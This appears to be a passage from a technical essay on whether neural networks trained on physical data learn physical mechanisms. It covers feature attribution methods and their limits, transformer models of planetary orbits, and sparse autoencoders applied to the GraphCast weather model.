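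Two sound methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. A chain with two links that can hold 1 and 3 tonnes can hold 1 tonne, the smaller of the two. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients and Shapley values on this function, min(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>), with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns the whole tonne to the weaker link, while Shapley values assign half a tonne to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

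### Why the scores cannot establish physical interpretability

The central argument about these methods is short:

1. Shapley values, LIME, gradients and integrated gradients depend only on the function that takes inputs to outputs.
2. Physical interpretability concerns how the model computes that function.
3. These scores therefore cannot establish that a model is physically interpretable.

The first statement follows from the formulas, which contain only outputs of *f* and their slopes. Sundararajan and colleagues made it a requirement, "implementation invariance", under which two networks that give the same output for every input must receive the same scores. This is reasonable because training can settle on different parameters for the same function, and the choice of which inputs to credit shouldn't depend on those parameters. But the requirement discards the information needed to support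 a claim about internal steps.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can be the same for two programs that calculate force differently. One program could use a table that lists the force for every whole number of kilograms and of metres per second squared, and interpolate between neighbouring entries in both directions. This interpolation is exact for a product, so the program returns the right force for every mass and acceleration the table covers. Both methods give its inputs 3 and 3, as they do for a model that multiplies mass by acceleration. The table program multiplies only when it interpolates, to work out how near a point lies to each entry.

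A critic might still see some physics in a table of forces. Consider then a network that computes

*f* = [(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)² − (*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)²] / 4.

A model can also multiply a mass m by an acceleration a by computing ((m + a)² − (m − a)²)/4, which always equals ma. For inputs of 2 and 3, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6, and feature attribution again gives each input a score of 3. But the intermediate quantities, m + a and m − a, have no physical meaning. Swapping activations between two runs could expose the difference between this calculation and direct multiplication.

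An analyst computes attribution scores from the model's outputs, so the scores can't add evidence about physical steps beyond what the outputs already contain. Scores that match physical expectations in many conditions may still make physical steps more likely, and they have the advantage of summarising the outputs in a form that an expert can understand.

The argument does not cover every attribution method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SHAP satisfies implementation invariance, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network, dividing each node's share among the nodes that fed it. Grad-CAM uses the filter maps of one layer inside the network. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore receive different scores from these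 methods.

Grad-CAM maps where the useful patterns lie in a picture but does not identify the quantity that the network computes from them. Relevance propagation scores nodes inside the network, but an analyst has to find out separately what each node represents. For one common type of network, in which the nodes output max(0, *z*) and have no added constants, Sarpong and Commey note that the standard form of relevance propagation reduces to input × gradient, so it adds nothing to the simpler methods.

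An analyst can also apply Shapley values or integrated gradients to activations instead of inputs. If she has already shown that certain activations encode a bearing's knock rate, a high score for them is some evidence that the diagnosis uses that rate. This supports the condition that the output depends on the physical quantity, but the first two conditions still need their own evidence.

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, also distinguishes attribution from tracing a network's internal operations, but argues further that explanations in general require the true causal model of the relevant system. For a bearing, that model would include the crack and the knock as well as the network.

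### Two thermometers in one bath

The lookup table has the same scores as a physical calculation but different steps. Scores can also differ between models that report the same physical quantity. For example, two thermometers in the same oil bath always agree, and both now read 10 degrees above normal. One model reports the first reading and ignores the second, while another reports the average of the two. Both give the temperature of the bath, and no recording from the bath could distinguish them. With normal temperature as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values give (10, 0) for the first model and (5, 5) for the second. An engineer who compared the scores might think the models had learned different physics.

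The difference arises because the Shapley calculation runs the models on a combination that never occurs, with one thermometer at 10 and the other at 0. Some versions of SHAP avoid this by replacing a missing reading with the value implied by the other reading. Either thermometer alone then implies an output of 10, so the attributions are (5, 5) for both models. But this gives the second thermometer half the credit even in the model that ignores it.

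*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each trained model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. The proof uses the fact that, among models that predict about equally well, some rely more on the first thermometer and some on the second. A ranking that places one thermometer above the other must therefore either change from model to model or be wrong about some of them. Avoiding both problems requires declaring the two thermometers tied.

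They also found that importance rankings were unstable in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets. Averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models brought reversals below 1 per cent, but left interchangeable inputs tied. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that individual scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. This works well for the thermometers, since the pair together scores 10 in both models. It requires the analyst to know which inputs belong together, and physical knowledge is often a good guide.

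### Sanity checks

Some attribution methods have a more basic fault in that their saliency maps barely depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaced a trained image network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after. The second shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network has learned no relation between images and labels, so a map that explains that relation should change.

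Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every parameter was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using a network. For integrated gradients and input × gradient, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its correlation with the original almost at once. A user looking only at the picture could have mistaken the map of a randomized network for a real explanation.

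Later work qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified respond to random parameters. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), however, the outcome depends on the task. That study built images containing several objects and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the right object for each network and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

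Passing this test is weak evidence for a claim about physics. Randomizing a network's parameters changes the function it computes, so any method that responds to the function should respond to the change. The force table would pass the equivalent test, because filling it with random numbers would change its scores.

### A positive score and a falling output

These scores may not even show whether increasing an input raises or lowers the model's output. A slightly unbalanced rotor vibrates most strongly at one critical speed. Suppose a model correctly predicts no vibration at rest, 10 units at a critical speed of 3,000 revolutions per minute, and 4 units at 4,000. At 4,000, with rest as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the speed a score of 4 − 0 = 4. An engineer might conclude from this positive score that running the rotor faster increases the vibration, but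 above the critical speed, vibration falls as speed rises.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this kind of example into a theorem. It covers methods that are complete and also linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, every input is scored by its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For any behaviour near the input of interest and any score, there is a model that combines the two, because the score also depends on what the function does on the way to the baseline. A user may want to decide from the score whether the output rises or falls with an input. If the sensitivity and the specificity are the worst-case chances of being right for each of the two kinds of model, then for every decision rule

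specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves equality. The theorem assumes that the class of models can represent simple piecewise-linear functions, as neural networks can, and that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood in question.

This is a worst-case result, so networks trained on real data may not behave so badly. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues retrained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets and checked the conclusions against the networks' actual responses. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing, both on whether raising an input would raise the output and on whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Gradients are provably reliable for small enough changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing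 the input and running the model again. With the rotor model, an engineer would set the speed to 4,100 revolutions per minute and read the new prediction.

The theorem is about methods that have both completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe it as proving that the two cannot coexist. The rotor's score of 4 is the correct difference between running and standing still, so the theorem does not imply that the scores are miscalculated.

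### Benchmarks with known answers

For most real problems nobody knows the right scores, so researchers have often judged attribution maps by whether they look sensible. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, built a problem in which the right scores are known. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature at 458 grid points, with the correlations of real oceans. From each map they calculated a made-up regional climate value as a sum,

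*F*(*X*) = *C*<sub>1</sub>(*X*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *C*<sub>458</sub>(*X*<sub>458</sub>),

where each *C<sub>i</sub>* is a bent line through zero. With a baseline of zero, the true contribution of grid point *i* is simply *C<sub>i</sub>*(*X<sub>i</sub>*).

A network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained slightly more than 99 per cent of the variation in the rest, compared with 65 per cent for linear regression. Mamalakis and colleagues then compared each method's scores with the true contributions on 100,000 test maps. The average correlation was about 0.8 for integrated gradients, input × gradient, the standard form of relevance propagation, and a method that sets one input at a time to zero. For plain gradients it was almost zero, because they measure how the output would respond to a small change, not how much each grid point has contributed. This is not a defect in the gradients, but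 one popular variant of relevance propagation was defective because it mixed up positive and negative contributions in every test map. A second benchmark, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), extended the approach to image networks, using pictures of circular and square frames in which the sign of each pixel's contribution is known.

The sum makes the true contributions easy to define, but it also excludes any interaction between grid points, so a formula as simple as force = mass × acceleration could not appear in the 2021 benchmark. Higgs and colleagues went beyond this with the Lorenz system, a much-studied model of chaotic convection:

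d*x*/d*t* = 10(*y* − *x*), d*y*/d*t* = *x*(28 − *z*) − *y*, d*z*/d*t* = *xy* − (8/3)*z*.

Its state circles within two lobes shaped like a butterfly's wings and crosses between them at irregular intervals. They trained a network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, with an *R*² of 0.9999. They then used the equations alone to calculate how the true future state responds to small changes in the present one. These responses gave them a reference for gradients, and they applied the formulas for input × gradient and integrated gradients to the same responses to get references for those methods.

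Each family of methods agreed best with its own reference. Excluding one variant of relevance propagation, score sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and only 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The network's scores were often furthest from the references where its forecasts were best. Inside the lobes, small errors hardly grow, so a network can respond wrongly to small changes and still forecast well. Between the lobes, where errors grow fast and forecasting is harder, the network's responses were closer to the true ones.

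Comparing a network's slopes with those of known equations is a stricter test than forecast accuracy, and engineers could use it wherever they have equations they trust. It still tests physical consistency, but in the network's responses as well as its predictions. A network that passed perfectly would compute the right function, but not necessarily through the same steps as the equations. In this study, the equations advance the state in 25 small increments, while the network goes directly from the first state to the last.

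### Equally good models of the same material

In materials science, researchers often want attribution scores to show which properties of a material matter. In one of three cases in *Diverse Explanations From Data-Driven and Domain-Driven Perspectives in the Physical Sciences*, Li, Wang and Barnard (2024) trained a random forest, a second kind of tree-based model and a neural network on simulated nanoparticles of palladium, gold and platinum. The three models predicted about equally well, with *R*² between 0.74 and 0.75. The tree-based models ranked the particles' features similarly, but the neural network ranked them quite differently. When Li and colleagues applied SHAP, integrated gradients and a third method to the neural network alone, the methods agreed on some important features but ordered others differently.

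In another case, Li and colleagues scored elements by their importance for predicting the bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression. Iridium and platinum were among the most important individual elements, as a materials scientist would expect from their strong bonds. When the team scored pairs of elements instead, potassium and chlorine became more prominent. They think this reflects the influence of these elements on crystal structure. That is plausible, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

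The last case was a set of 1,513 compounds, some of which block an enzyme called BACE-1. Four models classified them with average accuracies between 77 and 82 per cent. For one molecule, LIME scored the same fragment as evidence for blocking in some models and against it in others. A chemist using these scores to decide whether to keep the fragment would reach opposite conclusions depending on the model, even though the models had similar accuracy.

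Part of such disagreement comes from the methods. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found that in simple cases the scores from different methods are often proportional and differ mainly because the methods use different baselines. Stating the baseline would resolve some of these conflicts. It would not help with the nanoparticles where different models gave different rankings, because those models may compute different functions or divide credit differently among correlated features.

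Li and colleagues suggest training many good models and choosing those that best fit scientists' expectations and domain knowledge. This is reasonable if the aim is a model that chemists will find useful. But agreement between the chosen model and accepted theory then isn't evidence for either, because the researchers selected for it. The procedure also favours plausible explanations without testing whether they are faithful to the model.

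### What attribution is good for

Attribution is better at refuting a claim about a model than at establishing one. If a function does not depend on an input, integrated gradients and baseline Shapley values give that input a score of zero. A non-zero score therefore proves that the model's output depends on the input somewhere between the baseline and the actual value. For example, if the metal token in the corner of a chest X-ray gets a high score, the model isn't relying on the lungs alone. But a score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores an input, because positive and negative effects can cancel.

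This makes attribution an easy way to find shortcuts, as long as the shortcut occupies different inputs from the real signal. Attribution can single out a token in an image, because the token occupies particular pixels, but not the hum of the test rig, which overlaps with the knock throughout the recording.

A faulty sensor usually does have its own input. Suppose the second thermometer in the oil bath sticks at 60 degrees above normal while the first still reads 10. The averaging model now outputs 35, and its scores are 5 and 30. An operator who sees an odd prediction can go straight to the second thermometer without needing an account of the model's internal steps. This is also why attribution appeals to engineers who work with a reactor's many signals. The difference between (10, 0) and (5, 5) is useful here because it shows which model would go wrong if a particular thermometer failed.

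Feature attribution has also helped developers and scientists. Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to debug networks and to extract rules from them. Higgs and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained an ensemble of decision trees to predict the characteristics of the low-pressure systems that bring much of the rain in the South Asian monsoon. The researchers removed inputs until no two had a correlation of 0.5 or more, which reduces the thermometer problem. They then used Shapley values to identify possible mechanisms by which the systems intensify.

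Such a suggestion is a hypothesis about the atmosphere, and meteorologists can test it on observations or in a physical simulator without knowing how the trees make their predictions. If the tests support it, the scores have helped them discover some physics, even if the model works quite differently.

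## Accurate prediction without the law: planetary orbits

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether accurate prediction brings the physical mechanism with it, because physicists know the mechanism and also have an accurate description that leaves it out. In the 17th century the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted positions very precisely, and Isaac Newton later derived them from a force. Two bodies with masses *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> at distance *r* attract each other with a force

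*F* = *Gm*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*²,

which changes a planet's velocity from moment to moment. A network trained only on positions could arrive at either account, or at neither.

### Gravity from a network with Newton's other laws in it

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) had an early success in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They trained a network on 30 years of positions for 31 bodies, comprising the sun, the planets and the larger moons. One component of the network computed an interaction for each pair of bodies. The researchers built in Newton's third law by making the two bodies' interactions equal and opposite. They built in his second law by dividing the sum of the interactions on each body by a trainable number to get its acceleration, which makes that number the body's mass. Training had to find only the form of the interaction and the masses.

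Lemos and colleagues then applied symbolic regression to the interaction component. This method builds formulas from a list of variables and operations, changes and recombines them, and keeps those that gain the most accuracy for the least added complexity. The search takes a lot of computation, because ten symbols already make ten trillion strings of length 13. The best-scoring of more than a hundred million candidates had the form of Newton's law of gravity. When they replaced the trained component with this formula and fitted the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The formula also forecast the orbits better than the network it came from. They stress that nobody can discover a law this way without some prior assumptions, and theirs included two of Newton's three laws of motion.

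### Orbits written as tokens

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a general-purpose network could do the same without such help in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems of up to ten planets each. A transformer usually works on tokens, discrete symbols such as words, so they divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The axes ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's distance from the sun), so each bin was about 2 million kilometres wide. The network learned to predict the next position from all the earlier ones in a sequence of 1,000. The training data contained 20 billion tokens.

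On solar systems outside the training set, the model's predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999, leaving less than a ten-thousandth of the variation in the positions unexplained. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planets don't move when predicting one step ahead, and still about a thousand times smaller at a hundred steps.

### The inductive bias probe

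Vafa and colleagues tested whether these predictions relied on Newton's mechanics by giving the network new tasks. Any method that learns from a few examples has to extrapolate to cases it has not seen, and the functions it tends to arrive at are its inductive bias. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future motion depends on its state, which consists of the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. A network that has learned this mechanics should base its extrapolations on this state.

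The inductive bias probe tests this by fine-tuning the network, which means training it further on a small new dataset. The researchers generated 100 datasets of 100 orbits each. They paired each orbit with one number, computed from the true state by a randomly chosen linear formula. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset and ran all 100 copies on the same held-out orbits.

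Suppose two planets have different histories but end up in nearly the same state. Every one of the linear formulas then gives them nearly the same number, so each copy should too, whichever formula it was learning. If *m<sub>k</sub>*(*x*) is the prediction of copy *k* for orbit *x*, the average disagreement between two orbits is

*D*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *x<sub>j</sub>*) = (1/100) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [*m<sub>k</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) − *m<sub>k</sub>*(*x<sub>j</sub>*)]².

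Vafa and colleagues compared this with the disagreement of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as input and learns from the same examples. The two would have risen together if the network extrapolated by state, but they did not. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in almost the same state.

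The probe measures only which orbits the network treats as alike. It doesn't score the predictions as right or wrong, since 100 examples may leave several acceptable ways to continue. In the board game Othello, where the state is the board position, the same method gave a clue to what networks use instead. They tended to treat different boards as alike if the same next moves were legal on both. Training on next moves had rewarded them only for capturing "enough of" the board to find those moves.

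### Five formulas for one force

In a more direct experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. They first trained it on the planets of our own solar system, using the true force vector at 1 per cent of the positions, and it predicted the force poorly at the remaining positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems, drew five samples of 1,000 predictions, and ran symbolic regression on each sample.

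| Sample | Formula that best described the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*<sub>2</sub>) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*<sub>1</sub>)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*<sub>1</sub>) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e<sup>*m*<sub>2</sub></sup>)) |

None of the formulas contains both masses, and formulas 2, 3 and 5 leave out the distance. Under Newton's law, doubling a planet's distance cuts the force on it to a quarter, but under those three formulas the force would not change.

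Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But the five formulas are weak evidence that the network contains five different laws, because all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function. When no short formula fits a function well, symbolic regression returns whichever poor fit scores best on the sample, and a new sample can easily change which formula that is. The formulas are still good evidence that the predictions do not follow Newton's law.

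The oracle in this experiment was given the true masses, positions and velocities. It found the two labelled cases with the most similar states and predicted from their forces. Symbolic regression on its predictions recovered *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*² for all five samples, so the task was feasible for a model that had the right state. But the oracle is a look-up table, so passing this test would have shown only that the transformer was physically consistent.

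The oracle also had the advantage of being given the masses. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but needs a stronger pull for the same acceleration, so its mass cancels out of its motion. The force depends on the planet's mass, but that mass can barely be inferred from the planet's orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a new network on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, with positions measured from the centre of mass. The two bodies' distances from the centre give the ratio of their masses, and their orbital period gives the total, so the positions determine the force. The resulting formula was still wrong, this time *m*<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−*r*</sup>.

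Three language models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) mostly did poorly on a smaller version of the task. They were given whole orbits with ten true force values per orbit, without being told that the values were forces. Much stronger models have replaced all three, so this result is now of limited use.

### Seven thousand unrelated places

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies a mundane cause for part of the failure. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers, here 768 of them, which are random at first and change during training. Before training, the lists for two neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501.

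Liu and colleagues took the trained network that Vafa's team had released and fitted a linear probe to see how well these lists reflected the true coordinates. The *R*² was about 0.86 on both axes. The network had learned roughly where each bin lay, but when the researchers drew a circular orbit using the positions read from the lists, the orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. They argue that a network that represents positions this imprecisely cannot calculate distances reliably, and so cannot calculate gravity.

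This goes a little too far. The network placed planets in the right bins with great accuracy, so precise information about position must exist somewhere in its computation, perhaps in a form that a linear probe of the token lists misses. Liu and colleagues concede that the map could be non-linear. Still, the bins clearly made the problem harder. In experiments with a simple sine wave, the unexplained part of the map followed

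1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 *V*<sup>1.33</sup>/*D*<sup>1.15</sup>,

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Vafa's team had tried the obvious remedy, replacing the bins with coordinates given as ordinary numbers, and found that it worked worse. Liu and colleagues traced this to the network feeding each prediction back in as input for the next, so that small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies off. When they added random noise to the input positions during training, the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary coordinates worked better than bins for every size of training set they tried.

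### An ellipse or a force

Even with a perfect map, the network did not turn to forces. What decided the matter was the length of its context, meaning the number of past positions it could use. Newton's law needs very few. If *Δt* is a short time step and *M* the mass of the star, then approximately

**r**<sub>next</sub> = 2**r**<sub>now</sub> − **r**<sub>before</sub> − (*GM*/|**r**<sub>now</sub>|³) **r**<sub>now</sub> *Δt*².

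The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. Liu and colleagues simulated their orbits with *GM* = 1 and a time step of 0.2. For a planet on a circle of radius 1 that is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago, the formula gives the next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimals.

They trained networks with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for two sets of quantities. The Newtonian set was the strength of the force and its two components. The Keplerian set was half the length of the ellipse, half its width, and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector. This vector points from the star toward the planet's closest approach and is longer for more elongated orbits. The Keplerian quantities stay constant along an orbit, while the force changes.

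| Context | Forces (*R*²) | Ellipse (*R*²) | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | more accurate |

Between these extremes, lengthening the context steadily made the ellipse easier for a probe to recover and the force harder. An *R*² of 0.9 is weaker than it may look, because it leaves a hundred times as much of the force unexplained as 0.999 does. A probe should also find some trace of the force whatever the network computes, because the force is a fixed function of the planet's current position, which every network received as input.

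The last column shows that the network whose activations resembled Kepler's ellipses predicted better over long periods than the one whose activations resembled Newton's forces, so choosing between them on accuracy would mean picking the one without the force. Liu and colleagues attribute the better predictions to the Keplerian network's resistance to noise, and a rough calculation supports this. If each coordinate is off by 0.01, a velocity computed from two positions 0.2 time units apart is typically off by 0.07, or 7 per cent of the speed of the planet in the example. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most of those errors.

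The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because every star in these simulations had the same mass. In the simulations by Vafa's team, the stars ranged from half to five times the mass of the sun. Two positions give a planet's location and speed, but not how strongly its star pulls on it. A context of 2 is therefore enough for a Newtonian calculation only if the network can treat the star's mass as a constant.

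The evidence also consists entirely of linear probes, so the networks may not use what they encode. This matters in mechanics, because several correct methods may be readable in the same network. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained transformers to predict a mass on a spring and looked for three standard ways of computing the next step. One of them, the matrix exponential, multiplies position and velocity by a fixed table of four numbers:

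*x*<sub>next</sub> = *x* cos(*ωΔt*) + (*v*/*ω*) sin(*ωΔt*), *v*<sub>next</sub> = −*ωx* sin(*ωΔt*) + *v* cos(*ωΔt*),

where *ω* is the rate of oscillation. It is exact, and it never computes the force of the spring. The other two build up the step from accelerations and similar terms. Probes found the ingredients of all three.

To choose between them, Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether networks that encoded a method's ingredient better made better predictions, whether the ingredient accounted for nearly all the variation in some group of activations, and whether changing it changed the output as the method requires. On balance, the evidence favoured the matrix exponential. The last test is hard to pass; even on a simpler task, multiplying by an unknown constant, it succeeded fully in only 4 of 25 networks and partly in 5 more.

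The same kind of intervention would show whether the short-context orbit network uses the forces it encodes to make its predictions. At distance 1, the pull is 1 and moves the planet 0.04 towards the star over one step. At distance 2, the pull is 0.25 and moves the planet 0.01. If the network uses these forces, copying the force activations from a run at distance 2 into a run at distance 1 should move the predicted position outwards by 0.03.

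### Which account is the mechanism?

If such interventions confirmed that one network computes each step from the force and the other continues an ellipse, the second could still reasonably be called physical. The length of the ellipse determines the planet's energy, and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector is a conserved quantity in Newtonian mechanics. The two networks would represent the same information in different forms because, given *GM*, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and its ellipse and position determine the force.

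The accounts differ in which changes they can handle. Suppose something pushes the planet on the circle of radius 1 and raises its speed from 1 to 1.1. Its new orbit is an ellipse with a half-length of 1/(2 − 1.1²), or about 1.27, and its year is 42 per cent longer. Newton's law gives this result directly. A network that computes each step from the force would be right again as soon as both positions in its context came after the push. A network that fits one ellipse to its last 100 positions would be fitting it to points from two orbits until the old orbit had dropped out of its context. Kepler's rules describe the orbits before and after the push, but not how the push turns one into the other.

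With noisy measurements and no pushes, the network given 100 positions has the advantage. If the star's mass changed, the short-context network would keep using the old force because its input is too short to reveal the change, whereas 100 positions at least contain the information needed to correct it. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on forces would cope better with unfamiliar conditions.

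The mechanism of an orbit is therefore whichever account gives the right answer under the changes its user cares about. The ellipse may be enough for an astronomer who forecasts undisturbed planets, but an engineer who has to fire a spacecraft's thrusters needs the force. As with the mass on a spring, researchers can determine by experiment whether a network matches a specified account. The five formulas in the table above match no account of gravity at any level.

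### What fine-tuning measures

Physical interpretability is a property of a fixed network, but the inductive bias probe changes the network's parameters through fine-tuning before it measures anything. A network might calculate forces when making every prediction and still fail the probe if fine-tuning did not use them. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that they are studying a learning algorithm, and they defend this choice by pointing out that people use large pretrained networks as starting points for new tasks.

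Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, shows that the worry is realistic. Park trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The cities were identified only by code numbers, yet the network's activations developed a recognisable map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on questions about them. Fine-tuning on angles let it answer every other kind of question about the new cities, whereas fine-tuning on distances taught it only distances. When the fine-tuning mix included distance questions, probes that located the real cities well misplaced the new ones, with errors nearly ten times as large as when it didn't. A network whose original training included the new cities placed them correctly. So whether a network extends a good map to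 new places can depend on the task used for fine-tuning.

A network's mistakes can mislead us about what it has learned, even without any fine-tuning. Vafa et al. (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and concluded from their mistakes that they were very far from having the true street map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the activations of the best of these networks, which was trained on random routes. The activations identified 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When the researchers edited the taxi's position in the activations, the network chose the right turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 cases, against 8 per cent for edits with random intersections. The network had a good map but made mistakes when it lost track of its position on it, and strengthening the position signal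 removed most of the illegal turns. Vafa et al.'s conclusion did fit a network trained on shortest routes, where only 13 per cent of the intersections could be identified that accurately.

No one has examined the orbit network as thoroughly. Liu and colleagues write that Vafa's team found no gravitational law in the network's internal representations, but Vafa's team tested only its predictions after fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues' own probe concerned the map of bins. The failure to learn forces from examples is well established, including under the fairer conditions of the two-body test. No one yet knows whether the original network computed ellipses, forces or something else to reach an *R*² of 0.9999.

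The probe may nevertheless pick up something that forecasts in familiar conditions miss. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers of almost the same size, again with 7,000 bins, and added various kinds of physical guidance. The version with the most accurate ordinary forecasts received extra information about how the bodies move relative to one another. Its squared error was 69 per cent lower than that of the same network without this information, but its orbits violated the conservation of angular momentum by a third more.

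A version trained to predict how its own activations change as a planet moves learned forces best. After fine-tuning on 25 force values per orbit, its predicted directions had an average cosine of 0.544 with the true ones, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.337 for the plain network. It was the most accurate version on very elongated orbits and on forecasts about three times as long, but not in ordinary conditions. Christou and colleagues ran the force test on only one trained copy of this version, so the link between learning forces and accuracy on harder orbits could be a coincidence.

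## Physical quantities inside trained weather models, and their behaviour in unseen conditions

An orbit is simple enough that researchers can list in advance the few quantities a network might compute. This is harder for the atmosphere, where temperature, wind, pressure and moisture vary from place to place and form storms, fronts and heatwaves. A weather network could represent any of these, or something that meteorologists have no name for.

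Much of the research on this question concerns GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind with 36.7 million parameters. It takes two states of the global atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. Feeding its predictions back in extends the forecast to ten days or more. Its training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast internally represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 nodes, each with 512 activations that 16 layers update in turn.

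### Splitting activations into features

Single activations in a neural weather model often respond to several unrelated things. Suppose a layer has two activations but represents three patterns. Desert heat pushes the activations in the direction (1, 0), sea ice in the direction (0, 1) and a cyclone in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The first activation rises for both heat and cyclones, so you can't tell from its value alone which is present. If the two activations are 3 and 4, they could come from 3 units of heat and 4 of ice, or from 5 units of cyclone.

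A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that favours explanations with few patterns, which here means the cyclone. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied one to GraphCast. If **v** stands for the 512 activations at one node, the autoencoder computes

***α*** = TopK(*W*<sub>enc</sub>(**v** − **b**)), **v̂** = *W*<sub>dec</sub>***α*** + **b**.

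The matrix *W*<sub>enc</sub> turns the activations into 4,096 numbers, and TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is a direction in the space of activations, called a feature, and ***α*** gives each feature's strength at that node. Adding the 32 active features, each multiplied by its strength, to the constant offset **b** gives **v̂**. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to bring **v̂** as close to **v** as possible, with an added penalty that revives features that have stopped appearing among the top 32.

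MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast on 40 years of weather without changing the model. They trained the autoencoder on 2.39 billion sets of 512 activations from layer 8, halfway through the network. They also tried other autoencoder sizes, from 2,048 to 16,384 features with 16 to 256 active at a time. Allowing more active features made the reconstruction more accurate.

Unlike a linear probe, an autoencoder doesn't need a quantity chosen in advance, so the analyst has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, if anything. The method assumes that each of the network's activation vectors is a sum of a few directions. A second autoencoder trained on the same activations may find different features.

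### Storms, sea ice and the mesh

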